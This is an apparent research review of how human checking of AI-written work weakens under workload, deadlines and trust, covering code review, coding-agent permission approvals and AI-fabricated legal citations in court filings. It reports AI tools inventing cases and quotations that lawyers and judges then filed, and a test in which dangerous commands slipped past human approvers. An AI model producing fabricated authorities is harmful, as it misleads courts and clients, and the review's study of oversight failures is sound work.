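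Reviewers write some comments to instruct an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, rather than to find errors. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted human comments from the same collection of pull requests and found that such instructions made up about 28% of comments on AI-written changes, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer whose agent needs fewer instructions will therefore write fewer comments, even when reading just as carefully.

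Duma and colleagues also found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, but this isn't clear evidence of neglect because the figure includes projects with no human-written changes to compare. Based on their counts, in projects with both kinds, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones.

Workload could also explain part of the trend. Yu and colleagues attribute the longer turnaround in their data mostly to time in the queue, which suggests a growing backlog. Yet slower reviews were hardly more likely to end in approval, so the backlog doesn't clearly account for the extra approvals. The data include no record of defects found after merging, which would help separate these explanations, so the study's proposals to rotate reviewers and audit long streaks of approvals are based on an explanation that may be wrong.

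### A company that tripled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They had roughly doubled it by April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times from early 2025, partly because more people were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

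The table shows how review changed. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the change in each share by the growth in volume.

| | Share of pull requests at the start | Share at the end | Growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times |
| Silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% | 3 times |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9 times |
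| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times |

The share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved, but the number of such changes grew by about two thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, so it covered a smaller share of the code as volume grew. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

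Waiting times fit this account. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed detailed human review, some through AI review and automatic approval. Where managers openly chose that route, nobody was rubber-stamping, but reviewers' silent approvals are harder to judge.

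Reviewers who were deferring to AI would probably examine AI-written changes less than others. The company labels these changes, which let the researchers compare labelled and unlabelled work by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the mandate, AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments, were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

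This points to volume rather than deference to AI, but the comparison has weaknesses. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried the AI label, so the unlabelled ones may have been unusual. If reviewers had come to trust all code more, whoever wrote it, the comparison would not show it. And some of the extra comments may have been instructions to agents, like those Duma and colleagues counted.

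Labels can also miss the code that gets the least review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Pull requests written by AI alone received more. Many of the people involved may be established contributors whom their colleagues trust, but that trust is not evidence about the AI's part of the work. The same problem arises when an analyst submits an AI-drafted memo under their own name.

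### The same pattern across 224 organisations

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 in public projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

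By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and 46% on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Multiplying the comment rates by the growth in output suggests that people wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more code, which is close to what happened at the company.

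The similar fall on both kinds of code is further evidence for overload, but it isn't conclusive. Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, which they treat as a minimum, so the "non-AI" group probably contains a good deal of AI-written code. AI code may also be more verbose, in which case comments per line would fall even if reviewers gave each change the same attention.

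Some accounts use automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 50% of these pull requests in early 2024, but later reviewed fewer than 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, the review rate dropped to about 40%.

Automated reviewers make comment counts harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests getting substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an AI reviewer. A firm that didn't record who wrote each comment would conclude that scrutiny had more than tripled, even if its human reviewers were reading less than before.

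### What a flat revert rate shows

Quality did not visibly collapse in the company study. When a change breaks something, developers often undo it with another pull request, called a revert. The share of pull requests that were reverted declined slightly, even though the share with a written human comment had nearly halved. After an AI-labelled change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature.

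Reverts should have risen if the missing comments had been preventing many sudden failures, but they didn't. This gives some support to the view that less checking was justified. However, AI reviewers had taken over much of the work by then, so the result can't show that the code would have been safe with light human review alone.

The revert rate is also a crude measure. Its denominator is all pull requests, so a large increase in new features can hide an increase in failures. The study estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, pull requests 1.8 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced, and the two possibilities have opposite implications for review.

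Slower kinds of damage would not appear in these figures. Code can work today and still repeat logic that exists elsewhere, or be so hard to follow that the next change takes twice as long. Developers rarely revert a pull request for these reasons. The researchers say that their measures do not capture incidents or maintainability, and they claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

### Approving each step or stepping in

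Coding agents add another kind of review, because they can ask permission many times during one task. A user can approve each command, or let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's data on its agent, Claude Code. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

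Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble. On this reading, a rising rate of automatic approval doesn't mean people have stopped supervising. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, partly supports this interpretation. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, a rate that held steady over time, and objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of prompts. Most of the supervision therefore came after the agent had finished a turn.

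People also seem to save their attention for larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which users made about 70% of decisions about what to do but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. Users who showed expertise in the task delegated more, with about 12 agent actions per prompt compared with five for novices, and succeeded about twice as often by the study's strictest measure. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so the link is tentative, but it doesn't suggest that people who delegate more are careless.

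According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be sensible.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request partway through each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

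Of the software evidence, this comes closest to measuring a catch rate that falls with repetition. It comes from a company that was announcing an automated replacement for these requests, and the testers worked in a test environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. Even so, the early rate of 17% is very low, and choosing to concentrate on bigger decisions is a poor reason to approve a plainly dangerous command.

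Supervision that tires developers may have a similar effect outside experiments. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey can't show whether the strain or the approvals came first.

### How far code resembles a memo

The findings on workload probably apply to the advisory firm. A manager who has to clear three times as many memos faces the same limit as the company's reviewers, and may write careful comments on a few and approve the rest without any. The flat revert rate applies much less, because software teams have protections that the manager lacks.

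The most important automated check on code is testing, which runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Software can also check a memo's links, citations and often its figures, but it has much more trouble finding hidden assumptions and omissions.

Code has such gaps too. If an agent misunderstands what the customer wanted and writes both the program and its tests, the tests may pass even though the program does the wrong thing. For these errors, a code reviewer is in much the same position as the manager. The reviewer's job may even be harder in one respect, because a 60-line change can affect a system of several million lines, while a ten-fact memo has ten sources to open.

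Teams can also undo many faulty code changes quickly, though not always the harm done in the meantime. A lease is harder for the retailer to undo, so the break-even error rate is lower for the memo.

Software teams also learn sooner whether they were right to trust a change. When one fails a test or breaks the product the next day, the reviewer has reason to check the next one more carefully. The manager may not learn for three years that the shops were a mistake, and by then will have approved hundreds of other memos with no sign that anything was wrong.

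## Whether deadlines, trust or habit cause the decline

Researchers can't use code review logs to separate the causes of less thorough review, because workload, reviewers' experience and the quality of the AI tend to rise together. In an experiment, they can change one of these and hold the others steady. In most of the relevant experiments, people solve problems or make choices with AI advice, which is related to checking a draft but isn't the same task.

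### Time limits

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first experiment, 359 people worked without a time limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 80% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". People with access to the chatbot solved 31.5% of the puzzles on which it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

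The second experiment tested deadlines on 485 people. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no time limit. When people worked on a puzzle without AI, the deadline lowered the share of correct answers from 47% to 33%. But people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, however, time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender, though the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because the pooled figure compares following a wrong answer with both rejecting it and solving the puzzle. Under pressure, the share of cases in which people did both fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while the share in which they rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong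 one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. This second group therefore accounts for most of the lost corrections.

A manager in that position can send the memo back without knowing the right rent figure, but people may not use such an option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were given difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to that advice almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. Participants with access were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident.

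More time doesn't necessarily help either if the AI's answer comes first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council and to write an essay, using seven documents about polluted water, on whether to accept the polluter's settlement offer. Some had 10 minutes and others 30, and a chatbot was available at different stages. Essays earned points for valid arguments and uses of sources, and lost points for mistakes.

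| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the task | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the task | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Under the tight deadline, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, people who began alone scored about a point higher than those who began with the chatbot, although the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. The difference is clearer in the last column, where people who started with the chatbot gained much less from the extra 20 minutes. They looked at few additional documents while writing and added almost no arguments beyond those the chatbot had given them.

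This is some evidence against the staffing explanation, which predicts that reviewers with more time will check more carefully. A manager who reads the AI's recommendation first may likewise treat the question as settled, even with plenty of time to review it. But Zhi and colleagues assessed essays rather than error detection. In their own tests, the chatbot never misrepresented a document, so participants who checked the sources would probably have found few mistakes.

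Deadlines can also lead people to request AI output in larger pieces, which are harder to check even with the same effort. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four people from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon. All four described checking or adjusting the AI's output, although no team had rules about it. One, a computer science student, normally asked for code in small pieces that were easy to review, but during the event "had to let it write a bigger chunk of code". The student's own account is the only evidence for this change. Another participant, a software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem, "couldn't really judge a lot of the time", more because of weak mathematics than a lack of time.

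### Belief that the AI is good

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* provides the best evidence that people check an AI's work less when it has a good reputation. In his experiment, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a job that required mathematics. The résumés described real people whose maths test scores he knew. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. According to Collins, the weaker AI was right 75% of the time.

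Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged candidates less accurately than those with weaker AI. Everyone reviewed the same number of résumés, so differences in volume or repetition can't explain this. Some of the lost accuracy came from too little trust in the AI rather than inattention. The result was mainly due to experienced recruiters, who tended to think for themselves. This improved on the weaker AI's advice but did harm when the AI was perfect.

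In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, a better tool can produce worse decisions. As in Holstein and colleagues' model, a person weighs the effort of working out an answer against the risk of accepting the AI's. Suppose that effort always finds the right answer but offsets a tenth of the value of a correct decision. The person then checks only when the AI is more than 10% likely to be wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person checks everything and makes no mistakes, but if it is right 92% of the time, the person stops checking and gets 8% wrong. The results recover only when the AI is nearly perfect.

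In Lijo's basic model, by contrast, better AI never leads to more missed errors, because the reviewer reduces checking gradually instead of checking either completely or not at all, as the person in Dell'Acqua's model does.

Recruiters can adjust to an AI when they know how good it is, but people seem much worse at noticing a fault for themselves. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), participants screened résumés with AI recommendations that favoured White or non-White candidates to different degrees. They chose the two groups at similar rates without AI, but closely followed the recommendations when they had them, whichever group these favoured and however strong the bias.

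Surveys also link trust in AI to less critical thinking, but they can't show that one causes the other. Al-Sibai (2025), in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*, describes a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University in which 319 knowledge workers gave more than 900 examples of using AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about what it produced. They may have trusted it most on easy tasks that needed little thought. Their reports may also be unreliable. In Zhi and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, although their essays did. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more also accepted more wrong answers, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, which could have affected their trust.

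### Written reasons

An AI system can make its advice more convincing without making it more accurate. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 72 experts and 156 community screeners at MIT Solve, which runs contests for social ventures. Participants screened 48 entries to a health contest under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or the same kind of recommendation with written reasons.

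When the AI gave reasons, agreement with it rose by 12 percentage points on subjective criteria but did not change significantly on objective ones. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. The results probably differed between criteria because screeners could check a factual objection against the application but could not look up whether an opinion about an idea's quality was right. The retailer's memo contains both kinds of claim. A manager can open a source to check a rent figure, but may be more easily swayed by a well-written case for opening two shops.

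Mouse tracking showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to overrule it. Closer reading may expose errors, or people who already disagree may look for support for their view.

More agreement with AI isn't always bad. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both groups with AI screened better than the group without it. It also reports that adding reasons to the AI's decisions increased compliance but not screening quality. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, which appears to describe newer analysis of the same experiment, reports that people deferred more to the AI's wrong decisions when it gave reasons.

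Other experiments are less conclusive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations had no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, whether they were more or less persuasive. An exploratory analysis suggested that persuasive explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence figure. The differences between the four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the researchers conclude in their revised paper that no single kind works everywhere.

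### Reviewers who resist the AI

Some evidence suggests that people check AI's work more strictly than their colleagues' work. At the software company with the "2x" mandate, AI-labelled changes drew slightly more human comments than similar unlabelled ones. But an experiment that changed only the label found the opposite for some errors.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others.

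When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought AI had given it. In the researchers' regression, their revised marks were 0.30 points (22%) further from the fair mark, although the simple averages differed by only 0.20 points (1.59 versus 1.39 points away). When the mark was too high, thinking AI had given it made no significant difference. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, so neither a growing workload nor habit can explain the result.

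Trust is only a partial explanation. The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to the ability and responsibility teachers saw in the AI, yet teachers on average rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, even when its mark was too low. They may expect software to mark strictly and so find a low mark from it more believable.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), an online fact-checking experiment, provides stronger evidence of resistance. Participants gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore rely too much on their own judgement when checking a fact while being too lax about which facts to check, and an override rate would combine both effects.

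People also reject wrong advice more often when they have reason to. Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 people in their third experiment for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would have revealed how often the chatbot was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made people seek and follow AI advice less, though they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

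### Habit

Habit has the least experimental evidence of the three suspected causes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after about ten minutes of help did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it.

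Persistence matters in review, for example when a manager has searched a long source for a figure without finding it. But Liu and colleagues' participants weren't checking AI drafts, and ten minutes is too short to show the effect of approving memos for a year. They may also have done worse partly because using the AI had given them less practice at the task.

None of these experiments varied how many items people had to review or how long they had been reviewing. All of Dell'Acqua's recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, and those with weaker AI improved as they went, which is the reverse of habituation. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, refusals fell as requests accumulated, but that test compared different people.

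### An experiment that would separate the causes

Volume and deadlines are easy to confuse because both can reduce the minutes available for each draft. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning reviewers to four workloads:

| | 10 minutes per draft | 2.5 minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|
| 6 drafts | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| 24 drafts | 4 hours | 1 hour |

Within each workload, 2% of the drafts would contain a seeded error for half the reviewers, and 20% would for the other half. Too little time should lower catch rates throughout the right-hand column, while repetition should lower them as reviewers work through 24 drafts, even with ten minutes for each. A second session the next morning would help rule out tiredness.

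A lower catch rate with 2% errors would be harder to interpret, because reviewers might trust the drafts more or simply miss rare errors. The experimenters could tell some reviewers the wrong error rate, as Lijo did with AI reviewers. If people who wrongly expect 2% errors miss the same share of errors as people who really face 2%, their expectations are probably the cause.

Testing the conditions in combination would also show whether the causes depend on each other. For example, deadlines might do a lot of harm only when reviewers expect few errors. In that case, hurried reviewers would be using their trust in the AI to decide what to skip, and correcting a false belief about its accuracy might help even if the deadline stayed.

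To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 45%, such an experiment would need about 170 defective drafts in each group. That means 850 drafts per group when 20% are defective and 8,500 when 2% are. Reviewing the drafts in all eight groups would take about 3,900 hours, and more in practice because one reviewer's results aren't independent of each other.

A firm that already reviews thousands of drafts could do this more cheaply by planting errors in some of them and moving teams between workloads. It could also continue for months, since habituation may take that long to develop, and see whether reviewers still check lightly after a busy period ends.

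## Lawyers and judges checking AI drafts under threat of sanction

Court filings are a good real-world test of the accountability view. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis, and judges can fine those who have not. The other side can look up every case a brief cites and has a strong motive to do so.

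*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, some from lawyers and some from people representing themselves. Clearly, not all lawyers check AI-written briefs before filing, although Cao holds that they do because skipping the check would leave them worse off.

### What a citation check covers

Briefs cite earlier decisions to support their arguments. To check a citation fully, someone has to confirm that the case exists, that any quotation matches the court's opinion word for word, that the court's *holding* (its legal conclusion) supports the point in the brief, and that no later court has overruled the decision.

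Software can do the first step. A citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives the volume, series and page of a decision, so a program can find the decision in a database and compare the case name. It can also check quotations if it has the full opinion. Ehrlich (2026), in *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, recommends a Westlaw tool that does this, but warns that it checks only words inside quotation marks. It will not catch a paraphrase that misstates a holding.

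To check a holding, the reviewer has to work out what question the court decided and whether the facts were similar enough for the decision to apply. The reviewer can't do this by matching text. Competent lawyers disagree about these questions, and much of litigation consists of arguing about them.

AI can still help check citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave GPT-5 tools for searching case law. The model caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Newer models probably do better. GPT-5's overall scores imply that about six in ten of the citations it flagged were sound, and someone would have to read those cases to confirm it. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error, and in a brief with a lower error rate, false alarms would make up an even larger share of the flagged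 citations.

Thomson Reuters interviewed 17 people for *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), including nine judges and judicial officers and two state bar attorneys. Most of the legal experts saw no need for sweeping new rules, because lawyers already have a duty to check what they file. Judge Maritza Braswell said the diligence required is the same as before.

Ehrlich, an appellate lawyer, agrees about the duty but argues it now takes more work to meet. Lawyers who copy a sentence from an opinion know it is there, but nobody has copied the quotations in an AI draft, so someone has to compare each one with the original. Rereading the brief doesn't help, because an invented quotation sounds like the court that supposedly wrote it, and experienced lawyers readily accept plausible legal language.

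Ehrlich himself nearly let a fabricated quotation into a brief. The AI draft had cited a case correctly and then described it correctly, so he had stopped checking the case by its third mention, where the quotation appeared. He found it just before passing the brief on for filing.

Thomson Reuters recommends that people independently verify all AI-generated legal content, but also calls manual verification of every citation and factual claim "unrealistic at scale". The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells research tools with citation checking, and three of its interviewees are its employees. Still, a court with more filings and the same number of clerks does face the capacity limit described earlier. Errors that nobody catches can end up in the court's own orders. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia judge issued an order containing AI-invented citations after trusting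 a draft from one party's lawyer.

### Where the check failed

Two federal judges withdrew error-filled orders in 2025 and later explained the errors in letters to the courts' administrative office. Julien Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' oral policy. Grassley (2025), the senator who asked for the explanation, noted that defence lawyers had found quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions and cases with misstated outcomes. Henry Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order.

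Both judges said that their drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that these drafts went onto the public record without any. If so, the cases are evidence of a gap in the workflow, not of reviewers becoming less careful. In their letters, neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft was issued under their name or said whether they had read it.

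Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft and has staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. The printouts show that the cases exist and make the rest of the review easier, but someone still has to read them.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), which involved a large law firm, the check failed when one lawyer handed work to another. Above the Law's *AI Tools Are A Starting Point — Not A Substitute — For Legal Research* (2026) quotes special master Michael Wilner's order. Lawyers had used AI to write the first draft of a brief, then sent it to colleagues without trying to verify it or disclosing where it came from. Colleagues who believed a person had found the cases would have had less reason to look them up. Wilner imposed $31,100 in costs and fees.

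In another 2025 case, *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a ten-lawyer firm told a New York federal court that the lead lawyer had looked up the cited cases and confirmed that they were real and relevant, but that nobody had compared the quotations with the opinions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025) quotes the firm's explanation.

Human review can fail even after a warning. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The court fined him $2,500 but did not sanction the firm.

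A written policy failed in April 2026 at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, its lawyers could use AI tools only after completing two training modules, which told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". After opposing lawyers found errors in a motion, the firm admitted in a letter to the bankruptcy court that the motion contained AI-invented material and that staff had not followed the AI policy. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's admission that its separate review of legal citations had also missed the errors.

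This is closer to rubber-stamping than the judges' cases, because a second review apparently took place and failed. The published parts of the letter don't show whether the reviewers opened the cited cases. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes the document as an emergency motion, so time may have been short, but the quoted passages don't give the deadline as a cause.

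Other lawyers have blamed deadlines. Liu and colleagues cite three cases in which lawyers said they lacked time to check AI-generated citations carefully. The legal blog internetcases describes a lawyer who knew that AI tools invent things but did not verify the quotations in his brief. He was ill and working to a shortened deadline to stop a client's deportation. The lawyers who gave these explanations were hoping for a lighter penalty. In the deportation case, the other side had already warned the lawyer about the fake quotations, and the court found that he had acted in bad faith.

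### What the number of cases can show

The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers.

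Vaquill's count of the US cases involving lawyers has risen steeply:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

On the accountability view, lawyers will check more after a sanction becomes widely known. *Mata v. Avianca* made headlines in 2023 when a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty over fictitious cases. Ehrlich expected other lawyers to learn from it to verify their citations, but the recorded instances of fictitious citations multiplied.

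That doesn't prove that lawyers check less, because nobody knows how many filings they now draft with AI. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × chance that a court notices and writes about it.

The total for US lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If they filed five times as many AI-assisted documents, and courts became three times as likely to record a problem, the share of those documents with invented material would not have changed. These multipliers are hypothetical, but both numbers have probably grown. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, research companies sell tools that find it, and Charlotin has built a citation checker. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Congress that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, so official statistics can't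 show whether the share has changed.

The list includes warnings as well as punishments, and Vaquill found a professional sanction recorded in only 116 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. The list probably underrepresents subtle errors, since an opponent can spot an invented case much more easily than a slightly overstated holding. More than half of the US cases involve people without lawyers, who may not know that AI invents cases and often have no access to commercial databases, so their errors provide little evidence about professional review.

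Even so, the known cases are hard to explain as a sensible choice to check less. Liu and colleagues asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents and found that the share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, 22% of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one such error at the 1.2% rate, and 74% would at the 6.6% rate.

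Looking up 20 cases at two minutes each takes 40 minutes. Using the earlier penalty figures, the check would be worthwhile if even one brief in 22 contained an invented case. Lawyers who skipped it had probably misjudged the risk or assumed that someone else had checked. In *Mata*, one of the lawyers claimed not to know that the tool could invent whole cases.

Larger fines may help with the first problem, but courts also reduce them for good reasons. The median was $3,000 among the US lawyer cases in which Vaquill found a dollar amount. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This encourages lawyers to admit errors, but it also weakens the deterrent against skipping the check for anyone who plans to apologise.

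A Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 over invented authorities but spared the local lawyer on the case, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility. Sparing him may have been fair, but if courts routinely did so, last-minute reviewers would have less reason to insist on more time.

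### Lawyers whose work never reaches a court

In much legal work, no opponent looks up the citations. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Legal Fact Verification with GenAI*, interviewed 18 lawyers who handle matters such as company takeovers, stock market listings and compliance. Their work is more like the advisory firm's memo than a court brief is, because a wrong fact may not surface for years.

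These lawyers start with the client's aims and the relevant law, then compare the client's documents with company databases, court records and other outside sources. They interview executives and shareholders, and for a stock market listing they may visit the site to confirm that the business operates as described. When they find new information, they often return to an earlier step.

This checking is difficult even without AI. Fourteen of the 18 complained that public records are scattered across many platforms. One said that some platforms are slow to update, so a lawyer can't tell whether missing information doesn't exist or hasn't appeared yet. Thirteen warned that companies may present even their public disclosures selectively. Former shareholders may refuse to talk, and lawyers working in an unfamiliar industry may not know what to look for.

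The lawyers mostly used AI for tasks surrounding this checking, such as getting an overview of an unfamiliar industry, suggesting search terms or listing risks in a contract. They did not trust it to decide whether a fact was true. Ten said AI saved time on routine documents. Fifteen said their personal responsibility made AI errors much more serious, and 14 worried about putting confidential documents into AI tools. Removing names and trade secrets first is another task that someone has to check.

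This supports the view that accountability makes people cautious, and the lawyers said they felt accountable even without an opponent checking their work. One said that a lawyer must manually verify every clause. But Han and colleagues relied on the lawyers' own accounts, and warn that actual practice may differ, particularly in fast-paced work. They recruited through personal contacts, and 14 of the 18 lawyers had three years' experience or less. The interviews therefore can't show whether a senior lawyer with six reports due the same day opens every source.

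### Whether checking uses up the time AI saves

Some of these lawyers said that tracing an AI answer back to its sources could take longer than verifying it by hand. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that, across legal practice, the more efficiently AI produces work, the more a lawyer has to verify manually, so the net value is often negligible. The argument rests on the tools' lack of a reliable connection to reality and on lawyers' duties of honesty to the court. Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

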